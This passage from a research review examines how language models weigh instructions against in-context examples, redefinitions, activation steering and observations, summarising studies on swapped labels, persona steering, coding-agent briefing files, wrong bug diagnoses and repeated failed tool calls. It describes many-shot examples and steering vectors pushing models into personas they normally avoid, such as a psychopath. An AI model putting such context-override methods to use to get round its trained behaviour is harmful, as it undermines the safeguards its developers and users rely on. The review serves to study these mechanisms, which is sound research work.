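A single sentence can override a rule. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another, then measured how probable each word was as the next token in an unfinished sentence. They tested 870 ordered pairs of 30 common words.

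Suppose the rule is that "letter" should be interpreted as "mouse", and the unfinished sentence is "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average across the pairs, such a rule raised the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0 to 59 percent and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18 to 2 percent. The researchers then placed one sentence between the rule and the unfinished sentence, without saying that it had anything to do with the rule. Its effect depended on how it used the two words:

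| Kind of sentence inserted, with an example | What it suggests | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs" | "letter" means mouse, as the rule says | Almost none |
| "She put a stamp on the mouse" | "mouse" means letter, the reverse of the rule | "mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| "The mouse eats crumbs" | Mice are still called "mouse" | "mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| "The letter arrived today" | "letter" keeps its old meaning too | "letter" loses probability but stays ahead |

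Without a rule, an inserted sentence barely changed the forecast. Goworek and Dubossarsky take this to mean that the model treats a redefinition as evidence it can revise. They also point out that one sentence had an effect that required repeated examples in Camassa and Shiller's study.

This can look sensible, because the rule concerns how to read "letter" and doesn't forbid calling a mouse a "mouse". If the next sentence calls a mouse a "mouse", a careful reader would go back to expecting that word. On this view, the sentence clarifies a rule that the model had first applied too broadly.

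Repetition could explain the reversals more simply, because both kinds of sentence that put "mouse" ahead contain "mouse". Once the rule has made both words plausible, a recently seen word might gain more probability. Goworek and Dubossarsky say their results don't rule out this kind of priming, but repetition can't explain the last row, where "letter" appears in the sentence and still loses probability.

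They also tried four other wordings of the rule on 56 pairs and report the same overall pattern. One wording applied the rule to "the next sentence only", so it should have lapsed once another sentence came in between. Another told the model to change only how it interprets the words, not how it produces them, so the rule shouldn't have affected the completion at all. The similar pattern under both suggests that the model did not closely follow the limits on where the rule applied. The study tested only this one model, without reasoning.

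### The familiar task instead of the requested one

Models sometimes fail to follow an instruction even when the prompt contains no examples. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave five Qwen3.5 models familiar tasks with unusual instructions, such as to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a review's sentiment, or give twice the answer to a sum. The models answered without reasoning. For the questions a model got right under normal instructions, they counted how often it still gave the normal answer.

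| Parameters | Wrong option (RACE-Middle) | Opposite sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | Doubled answer (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 94% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 84% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 37% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 9% | 18% |

Nothing in these prompts suggests that the instruction has lapsed, so the inference reading doesn't apply. The smallest models kept doing the task they knew from training. The smallest model's figure of 61 percent is based on very few questions, because that model solved only about 9 percent of the 180 sums under normal instructions.

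The middle-sized models' results depended heavily on wording. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model gave the true sentiment 57 percent of the time when asked for the opposite, but the standard deviation across three wordings of the request was 47 points. One wording must have worked nearly every time while another mostly failed. Researchers who test only one wording of an instruction against conflicting examples could therefore blame the examples for a failure that the wording caused.

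### Flipped labels

In an older series of experiments, the examples conflict with the meaning of the label words, and no instruction contradicts the examples. The prompt shows reviews with their labels swapped, so that praise is marked "negative" and complaints "positive". Unlike the random labels that Min and colleagues used, swapped labels follow a rule that a model can learn. A model that applies this rule will score below chance against the true labels.

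In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) showed models 16 examples per label, with the labels either correct or swapped. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, fell from 90.3 percent with correct labels to 22.5 percent with swapped ones, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models' accuracy rarely fell below chance. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 percent, but that of its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance at any size. They concluded that the ability to override a word's meaning emerges only in large models and that instruction tuning weakens it.

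Later work has revised both conclusions. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models with as few as 7 billion parameters could learn swapped labels to some extent. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the same for models with little more than a billion parameters, including some that don't use the Transformer design. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found that the tendency to follow swapped labels still grew with size within one family of models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The increase was gradual and occurred at sizes well below those where Wei and colleagues located it.

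*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that larger models were more easily swayed by swapped labels, in both base and chat versions. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that models that had lost the ability to follow swapped labels after instruction tuning regained it when trained on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, even though none of those labels were swapped. This loss therefore seems to come from particular kinds of tuning.

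Models find swapped labels harder to follow than ordinary ones, even when they succeed. Kossen and colleagues added examples until the prompt was full, and the models' predictions levelled off at a lower confidence than with correct labels. They conclude that examples can't fully overcome what a model learned in training. Their models date from 2023 or earlier, and none had been trained with human feedback, so the limit may not hold for current ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model learned swapped labels for financial news but needed substantially more examples than to take on a persona. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that examples alone still worked badly when "yes" and "no" were swapped in a navigation puzzle, but fine-tuning worked much better.

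In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave models an instruction to classify a review as positive or negative, followed by up to eight examples with swapped labels. Krishna Kumar reports an "override rate" of exactly zero for models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

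With eight swapped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the examples on 52 to 53 percent of reviews and the instruction on the rest. A single swapped example had lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points, so the examples were still gaining influence when the experiment stopped. An earlier survey, *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), describes a stronger effect, in which models given a detailed task definition and a few examples relied on the examples and ignored the definition.

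Larger models seem better at departing from a trained habit, whether the prompt contains an instruction to do so, as in Farajidizaji and Raina's tests, or examples of doing so. This may be why general ability predicted so little in Camassa and Shiller's fixed-phrase conversations. Both the instruction and the examples were in the prompt, and being good at following prompts doesn't determine which of the two a model follows.

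Kossen and colleagues also tried stating the swap in words before the examples, for instance that "negative means positive and positive means negative". This true description, which agrees with the samples, helped at least some models when there were few examples, as extra samples would have, but made no difference once there were many. Performance sometimes dipped at intermediate numbers of examples, which Kossen and colleagues suggest could mean that the model was no longer using the description.

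## What inside the model settles the conflict?

A model that answers "EU" after a run of "EU" replies may have inferred that this answer is wanted, or it may just be copying. The answers alone rarely show which, so researchers have fitted equations to how the answers change and examined the network's internal states.

An internal state that varies with the answer could be a cause or a by-product. If changing the state also changes the answer, the state is at least part of the cause.

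### How a small change in evidence flips the answer

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues treat the conflict as one between two hypotheses, the model's default behaviour and the behaviour in the samples. The odds between the hypotheses start at a prior value, and each sample multiplies those odds by a factor, as each roll did in the fair-die mixture. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log odds are a starting value L₀ plus the evidence from the samples.

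For an ideal reasoner, N equally informative samples would give evidence proportional to N. Language models learn more slowly. Their average surprise at the nth example stays above its eventual floor by about A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Adding this up over N examples gives approximately

A N^(1−α) / (1−α)

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the evidence grows in the same way, which leads to

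log odds = L₀ + g N^(1−α)

where g is a constant that sets the strength of the evidence. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, and doubling it takes four times as many samples.

The S-shape comes from converting log odds back into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). The slope of this curve is p(1−p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.01 when p is 1 percent. So the same small amount of evidence moves the probability about 25 times as far at 50 percent as at 1 percent.

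Suppose g = 2, α = 0.5 and L₀ = −8, which means odds of about 3,000 to 1 against the behaviour in the samples. The last column adds 2 to the log odds in every row, for reasons explained below.

| Samples | Log odds | Probability of the behaviour shown | Probability with 2 added to the log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 9 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
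| 25 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 36 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

The first four samples supply half of the evidence needed to reach even odds, but they raise the probability by less than two percentage points. Between 9 and 25 samples, it jumps from 12 to 88 percent. The crossover point is

N* = (−L₀/g)^(1/(1−α))

which is 16 here. If L₀ were −16, the crossover would come at 64 samples.

To test the equation, the researchers gave models up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes or no to questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The answers matched one of five personas that models normally avoid, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B on financial sentences with permuted sentiment labels.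 Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 on personas, though it switched to the persona's answers after only a few examples.

The researchers tested these predictions on held-out strengths of an added intervention called steering, but they had already fitted the equation to the same persona and the same numbers of samples at other strengths. The correlations therefore don't show that the equation could predict a new persona or a much longer prompt. It is also easy to get a high correlation when many of the values lie close to 0 or 1. Predicting the crossover point is a harder test, and the correlations for it were 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

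Each measured probability was an average over 100 prompts. A smooth average could hide abrupt switches that happen at different points in different prompts, so the curve doesn't show that the model's forecast changes smoothly within one conversation.

A good fit to an S-shaped curve doesn't show that the model is weighing hypotheses. The log odds between two possible next tokens are the difference between the scores the network computes for them, so any component that adds to one score as samples accumulate can produce such a curve, even if it only copies. The persona questions rule out the simplest kind of copying, which is repeating the last answer. "Yes" matches the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model that repeated its last answer would be right only half the time. Conversations with one fixed reply don't rule this out, because repeating the last reply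 would always be right.

### Steering as a shift in the prior

As a Transformer processes a token, each layer adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream, which the network finally converts into next-token probabilities. Activation steering changes these numbers without changing the prompt or the weights. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the numbers for questions followed by either an answer that matched the persona or the opposite answer. They averaged the numbers for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector. While the model answered new questions, they added m times this vector at a single layer (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B).

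If the network represents a persona as a direction in the space of these numbers, each step in that direction should change the log odds by a fixed amount s, whatever the prompt contains:

log odds = L₀ + s m + g N^(1−α)

The last column of the table shows the case where s m = 2. Steering towards the persona by this amount moves the crossover from 16 samples to 9, and steering away from the persona by the same amount (s m = −2) moves the crossover to 25.

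Within a limited range, steering shifted the learning curve left or right, and the probability followed an S-shaped curve as m increased, as the equation predicts. With very large values of m, behaviour drifted towards chance, even in prompts with many examples. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Because steering is an intervention, the effects it did have show that the altered states influence the answer.

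The researchers interpret steering as a change in the model's prior. The equation can't confirm this, because adding a constant to the log odds before the samples has the same effect as adding it after them.

A written description might also add a constant to the log odds, but the study doesn't test this. It mentions instructions only as one kind of context, which would group them with the samples in the equation.

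The idea makes the testable prediction that a description is worth more samples when the prompt already contains more of them. If a sentence added 2 to the log odds in the example above, it would be worth 1 extra sample at the start, 9 after 16 samples and 21 after 100, because later samples carry less evidence. In the regression task of Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, the value of a complete and fully reliable description declined slightly as samples arrived. If the description's influence faded as an old coin flip's does, its contribution to the log odds would shrink towards zero.

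### One wrong example among several

In the persona tests, every sample supported the same behaviour. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied samples that disagree. One of their prompts says that a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, then gives four examples:

- 8 ? 6 = 14
- 3 ? 5 = 8
- 7 ? 2 = 5
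- 9 ? 4 = 13

The model has to work out 6 ? 3. Three examples are sums and one is a difference, so the examples conflict, but the list of operators is still true. In a second task, the examples are translations of invented words, and one translation is wrong.

An ideal reasoner that saw three sums and one difference would be almost certain that the operator was addition. If one example in ten were wrong, with the two other operators equally likely, each example would favour its operator over either rival by 18 to 1, and the four together would favour addition over subtraction by 324 to 1.

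The four models tested, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, did much worse than this, even though the prompts told them to think step by step. One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. The problem persisted even with seven correct examples and one wrong one. In the operator task, when the wrong example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from correct to incorrect, the new answer followed the wrong example's operator 81 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected from choosing at random between the two incorrect operators.

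The damage also depended on where in the list the wrong example appeared. An equation that uses only the number of samples for and against a hypothesis can't explain this.

Jiao and colleagues first looked for the conflict without altering the model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a layer's residual stream, to detect which operators the examples used. With one wrong example, the probes detected both the correct and the incorrect operator, most clearly in the early and middle layers. They then used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's state into token probabilities as though it were the last layer. Neither operator had much probability until the late layers. In the latest layer they list, the wrong example lowered the correct operator's probability from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the incorrect one's from 0 to 0.22.

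The researchers conclude that the network first encodes both rules, which creates the conflict, and later favours one. The probes are weak evidence for the first step because the researchers trained them to detect whether an operator appeared anywhere in the examples, and both operators did. A probe could therefore detect the wrong operator even if the network had already encoded it as an exception.

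The interventions are more informative. They involve attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. The researchers identified two groups:

- "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to certain positions in the list, and their output changes a lot when the example there is wrong.
- "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, shift their contribution from the correct operator towards the incorrect one.

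They then masked a few heads in each group, removing their contribution. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the operator task after masking eight heads.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +4.9% | +8.4% | −2.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9% | +1.9% | −2.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −2.6% |

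Because the changes are relative, a gain of 11.1 percent would take an accuracy of 60 percent to about 67. Masking random heads reduced accuracy, so the selected heads do contribute to the errors. But the gains are small in Qwen3-4B, and in Llama-3.2-3B masking five vulnerability heads made no difference. Most of the process that settles the conflict probably happens outside these few heads, or is spread widely enough that other heads take over when these are masked.

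Masking vulnerability heads in Qwen3-4B also reduced the incorrect operator's influence on the late heads, which supports a causal link between the phases. The late heads may have a fairly general role, since 10 of the top 20 in that model were the same for both tasks, compared with 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads.

### Attention is a poor measure of influence

Gupta and colleagues found no evidence that the attention a sample receives indicates its influence on the model's forecast. They used sequences of 100 coin flips, in which the middle flips came from one coin and the outer flips from another. They correlated the total attention on each group of flips with how well the model's forecast agreed with the ideal one, and got 0.02 and −0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. The share of attention on each group, measured in Llama-3.1-8B, predicted agreement no better.

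Attention still matters, because it is the only way a Transformer can bring information from earlier flips to the position where it makes the forecast. But you can't tell from the total attention what the heads do with that information, and heads with opposite effects can attend to the same flip. Similarly, Jiao and colleagues found that how much an individual head attended to an example was only weakly related to how much the head's output changed when that example was wrong.

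Gupta and colleagues changed the flips but not the attention, so their result is correlational. It also concerns the accuracy of the forecast, not the weight the model gives to a group of flips. A model could forecast badly because it weighs one group heavily.

### Copying heads and task vectors

Some heads, called induction heads, continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a conversation contains "Answer: EU" several times and ends with "Answer:". An induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier appearances of "Answer:" and raises the probability of "EU".

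*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads are a main source of in-context learning. In small networks built only from attention layers, removing most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning, perhaps because it made the networks worse at ordinary prediction and so left more for the context to improve. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, note that induction heads appear during training at about the same time as a sharp drop in prediction error. Researchers often cite this timing as evidence for the 2022 proposal, but it is a correlation.

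A model can learn to give antonyms from examples in its prompt, and copying can't explain this because the right answer to a new word usually appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers have found that the outputs of certain attention heads carry information about the task itself. To identify these heads, they average each head's output over prompts with correct examples, then insert each average into prompts with shuffled labels to see which ones restore the right answer. The sum of the best heads' averages is called a function vector. Adding the function vector for antonyms to a model's activations can make it produce antonyms without any examples in the prompt, as *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) explains.

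*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2-2B on sequences where the third item repeats the first. Without examples, the model was right 1 percent of the time. Adding a function vector raised this to 86 percent, while random vectors of the same size left it at 0.5 percent. When the researchers added the function vector but disabled nine heads that turn the rule into an answer, accuracy fell to 13 percent, so the vector supplies the rule but depends on those heads to apply it.

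In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) separately disabled function-vector heads and induction heads in twelve models. Disabling function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, especially in larger models. The two groups overlapped little, though heads in one group tended to score fairly high on the other's measure too.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings. The separation is clearer in some models than in others. Disabling the exact-token heads did not affect Llama-2-7B's ability to give synonyms, but it damaged Pythia's performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on far less text, and its two mechanisms may not have fully separated.

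### Do instructions and examples use the same heads?

If a written statement and a set of examples acted on the same internal representation, one equation might describe the effects of both. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares function vectors extracted from instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", with those extracted from examples of the same tasks.

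In the best models, adding an instruction vector raised accuracy on prompts with neither instructions nor examples from below 20 percent to above 50 percent. The instruction vectors came mostly from different heads than the vectors derived from examples. Of the top 20 heads for each method, only 4 were the same in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. The influence of instructions was also spread over more heads than the influence of examples.

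Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention.

These results count against the simplest account, in which a description and samples affect the same internal quantity from the start. Their effects could still converge later, and in the heads common to both methods, the activity from instructions and examples grew more similar in later layers.

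Training on instructions seems to strengthen the instruction route. In OLMo 2, instruction vectors became more effective after the model learned to imitate good answers, and again after it trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning, added little. Obedience followed a similar pattern in the OLMo model that Camassa and Shiller tested. Vectors from examples also worked in base models. This may help explain why the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested responded to flips but barely to a stated bias, though a stated probability isn't an instruction to perform a task.

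Davidson and colleagues never tested an instruction against examples of a different task. In their closest experiment, they added instruction vectors to prompts with ten examples whose labels were shuffled, and the vectors did poorly. This shows that misleading examples can weaken the effect of an instruction vector. It doesn't show how two clear signals would compete, because shuffled labels don't indicate any particular rival task.

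### Why a fixed phrase may be harder to resist

Camassa and Shiller suggest that competition between the two mechanisms explains why most models stopped following an instruction sooner when every scripted reply was the same phrase. When "EU" follows every question, induction heads can raise its probability directly, competing with whatever representation of "answer USA" the instruction has produced. French translations differ from turn to turn, so there is less to copy word for word. The examples must then work mainly by conveying the task "translate into French", which competes more evenly with "translate into Russian".

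They did not measure or alter anything inside the models, so this remains a hypothesis. It fits their follow-up tests, in which two of the three models resisted varied text better than repeated single words. They offer another explanation, that varied, natural replies resemble an assistant's usual output and help keep the model in the role it was trained for.

Llama 3.3 70B is a problem for both explanations because it resisted fixed phrases better than free text. Other heads may suppress copying in this model. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* cites previous work on copy suppression, in which some heads lower the probability of a word from the prompt that earlier parts of the network predict too strongly. Nobody has shown that this happens in the conversations with Llama.

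Disabling the induction heads during these conversations would be a more direct test. If copying is responsible, models should answer "USA" again but continue to translate into French, while disabling the same number of random heads should change neither behaviour. Disabling the heads that carry the French task should stop the translation but not bring back "USA". If neither intervention restores the instructed behaviour, the choice probably depends on parts of the network that these methods don't isolate.

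## Do agents act on what they were told about their environment or on what they observe?

An agent's choice of tool or file reveals less than a forecast would about whether it relies on what it was told or what it observed. Suppose its prompt states that a tool works 90 percent of the time, but the tool has worked in only six of ten calls so far. If the only alternative works half the time, the agent should keep using the tool whichever source it believes. Its choice shows which source it follows only when the two would lead to different actions.

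### People who read the odds and people who discover them

For more than twenty years, psychologists have compared how people choose when they are told the odds and when they observe outcomes. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguished decisions from description, such as a choice based on the leaflet in a packet of medicine, from decisions from experience, such as whether to back up a hard drive. It reported that the two can lead to very different choices. People who read the odds tend to choose as though rare outcomes were more likely than stated, while people who sample the outcomes tend to choose as though rare outcomes were less likely than they are. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap.

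Some of the gap comes from the samples. *Influence of an Intermediate Option on the Description-Experience Gap and Information Search* gives the example of an option that pays 3.28 a tenth of the time and 0.88 otherwise. Someone who draws from it seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the 3.28. With fifteen draws, the chance of never seeing it is 21 percent and the chance of seeing it just once is 34 percent, so more than half of fifteen-draw samples under-represent it. An ideal reasoner with no other information would undervalue the option too, so this part of the gap isn't a bias in how people think.

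### Labels that contradict the outcomes

Most of these experiments gave each person either the odds or the outcomes. *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience* (Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2016) reviews two studies that gave people both. Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) concluded that people neglect a description once they have experience. But the descriptions in their study matched the outcomes, so anyone who used the description had no reason to choose differently. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) found that a description did influence choices. It mentioned a 1 in 1,000 event that rarely or never happened during the experiment, so many participants read about the event but never saw it.

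Weiss-Cohen and colleagues created a real conflict by putting false labels on buttons. In their first experiment, one button always paid two points. The other paid five points either 20 or 80 percent of the time, and nothing otherwise. In the conflict conditions, its label gave 80 percent when the true figure was 20, and 20 percent when it was 80. Each participant in these conditions made 100 choices and saw after each one what both buttons had paid.

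Across three experiments, people relied mainly on the outcomes but still gave the labels some weight after many trials. False labels slightly reduced their earnings. In the first experiment, the average bonus was $0.67 with conflicting labels and $0.74 with accurate ones.

That remaining weight may have been reasonable, because the instructions told participants that the frequency of rewards "can fluctuate both up and down" because of how computers generate random numbers. A participant who believed this might have expected the outcomes to drift back towards the label. Without that instruction, the weight would look excessive. The researchers arranged the outcomes so that every ten matched the true rate exactly, and if the label could only be right or reversed, ten outcomes would favour the reversed figure by 4,096 to 1.

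The review *The description–experience gap* reports that people who get full descriptions and then feedback after every choice at first distort the stated odds in the usual ways, but the feedback corrects these distortions. A follow-up by Weiss-Cohen's group, *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience*, found that the complexity of the task also affects how much people use descriptions.

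### Twenty models choosing between gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, ran a similar comparison on 20 language models and 360 people. They used three pairs of gambles and showed each pair either as stated odds, such as a 70 percent chance of $100, or as a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. No prompt gave both, so the study can't show which one a model would follow if they conflicted.

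The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff. Across all conditions, the leading reasoning models' choices had a correlation of between 0.86 and 1 with those of an ideal payoff maximiser. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.14 for people. The figure for people may be this low because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the ideal.

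All the leading models moved further from the ideal when they saw histories of outcomes instead of stated odds. The shift was moderate for the leading reasoning models and large for the leading conversational ones. It was also large for the smaller open reasoning models, so reasoning alone doesn't prevent it. People, by contrast, came closer to the ideal with histories.

Some of this may be sampling error, as it is in people. In an example from Ge and colleagues, 15 of 20 payoffs are $100, which suggests a 75 percent chance of that payoff when the stated chance is 70 percent. The limit of 1,024 tokens per reply may also have left some reasoning models too little room to count a long history. But many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle.

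In tests by Pournemat and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini identified the most common outcome far more often from counts than from raw samples. This gap matters for experiments where the description and the log conflict, because a model that follows the description only because it can't make use of the log could appear to trust the description.

### Briefing files for coding agents

Many coding agents start a session by loading a written description of their environment. This context file, often named AGENTS.md, describes the software repository and the tools and conventions the agent should use. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one.

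Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured whether these files help. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The agents worked on 300 tasks from popular Python repositories and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file and once with a model-generated one. It also attempted the 138 tasks once with the developers' file.

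Generated files lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. Generated files had a clearer effect on cost, making the agents 20 to 23 percent more expensive to run.

The files mix instructions with descriptions, and the two had different effects. Agents mostly followed the instructions. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. That difference overstates the effect of the instructions, because a file that mentions uv probably belongs to a repository that needs it. But on the same tasks, agents also used more of a repository's own tools with a file than without one.

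Most of the context files include an overview of the repository, yet agents with a file did not reach the code they had to change in fewer steps. This makes sense in terms of effective sample size, because an agent can list a directory with one command, so a description of the directory saves it only about one observation. GPT-5.1 mini even took longer with the files, partly because it searched for them and read them again although they were already in its prompt.

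Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents act on a briefing. They did not make any of the files false, so their results don't show what an agent does when the repository contradicts the briefing.

### A wrong diagnosis that the model can recognise

Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) did supply false information in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*. They asked five models to repair 538 short Python programs, each with a bug. The prompt included a correct diagnosis, a confident diagnosis that blamed the wrong part of the program, or no diagnosis. One program called a function "to_back", but the function had been defined under the misspelled name "to_backt". The wrong diagnosis blamed the code that handles right turns. Qwen3-Coder rewrote that code and left the misspelling in place.

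A diagnosis of this kind combines a description ("the bug is here") with an instruction ("change this"). The table shows how often the repaired program passed all its tests. GPT-5.3 Codex ran with a low reasoning setting, and the other models ran without reasoning.

| Model | Passed with correct diagnosis | Passed with wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
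| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

In a separate prompt, Jaiswal and colleagues showed each model the same program and wrong diagnosis and asked whether the diagnosis identified the real cause. The models overwhelmingly answered that it did not. The researchers conclude that models recognise a wrong instruction and follow it anyway, and call this blind obedience.

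The figures support a weaker claim. Every model still repaired more than half of the programs despite the wrong diagnosis, so it often found the real bug. The drop from the second column to the third reflects both the harm from a wrong diagnosis and the loss of a correct one. Comparing the wrong diagnosis with no diagnosis would isolate the harm. A chart caption reports that the wrong diagnosis was worse than none only for the three open models, but the main text implies that it was worse for all five.

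The recognition test also lacks a control. The models apparently judged only wrong diagnoses, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have scored perfectly. Asking a model whether a diagnosis is right also prompts it to check the diagnosis, which asking for repaired code does not. The models could evidently detect many of the errors when asked, but they may not have detected them while writing the repair.

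A second experiment added observations. It took programs that a model had made worse by following a wrong diagnosis and gave the model up to five more attempts. Each time, the prompt showed a test that the current code failed and a new wrong diagnosis written by GPT-5.1 Codex. Models did not become more likely to escape from one attempt to the next. Each failure was direct evidence only against the previous diagnosis, but an ideal reasoner would have come to distrust the source after several bad diagnoses in a row. The result looks worse than it would in general because the experiment excluded every case where the model resisted at the start.

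Jaiswal and colleagues also report that more reasoning doesn't help, but their test can't settle this. Its prompts included no diagnosis, and most models used up the 5,000-token limit for each reply on reasoning before they wrote any code. In the other experiments on conflict covered here, including those with contrary scripted replies, reasoning usually helped.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

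An agent can also fail to act on an observation when no briefing contradicts it. When an agent's tool call fails, the surrounding software usually adds the call and its error message to the prompt so that the model will try something else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters try something else after seeing the error.

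Gumaan measured the probability of the failed call among four candidate calls and found that adding the failure to the prompt raised it from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. After the failure was added, the model's most likely output was an exact copy of the failed call in 19 percent of cases, compared with none before. Two of the six models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, never produced an exact copy, but the failed call became more probable for them too.

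To find the cause, Gumaan used a third version of the prompt, in which a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message. This splits the change in the log probability of the failed call into two parts:

log p(after failure) − log p(before) = [log p(after neutral) − log p(before)] + [log p(after failure) − log p(after neutral)]

The first bracket measures the effect of having the call in the prompt, and the second measures the added effect of reporting that it failed. For the smallest model, the first was 21.7 and the second was 2.2. If the error message had been discouraging the call, the second should have been strongly negative. Across the models, the presence of the call accounted for 83 percent of the increase. In a second task, repairing programs, the error messages did slightly discourage repetition, but copying increased it much more.

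Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks and varied what the prompt contained after a failure.

| After a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Call and error message stay in the prompt | 42% | 31% |
| Same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| A short description of the failure replaces both | 33% | 16% |
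| Nothing, because the software deletes the attempt | 33% | 80% |
| Call and error stay, but the software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% |

The model repeated calls most often when the attempt was deleted, because it always chose its most likely output and so made the same call when given the same prompt. Telling it not to repeat calls had no clear effect on repetition, but it solved more tasks with that instruction. Gumaan leaves open why. With only 24 tasks, most of the other differences in the middle column could be chance.

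These models are much smaller than those in most deployed agents, and the problem lessens as models get larger. Within the SmolLM2 family, the probability of repeating the failed call was 0.88 at 135 million parameters and 0.48 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted to all six models suggests that the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters. But leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on the figure. Much larger chat models still copied fixed phrases from scripted replies in Camassa and Shiller's conversations, so size may not remove the tendency completely.

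### Evidence that an agent never collects

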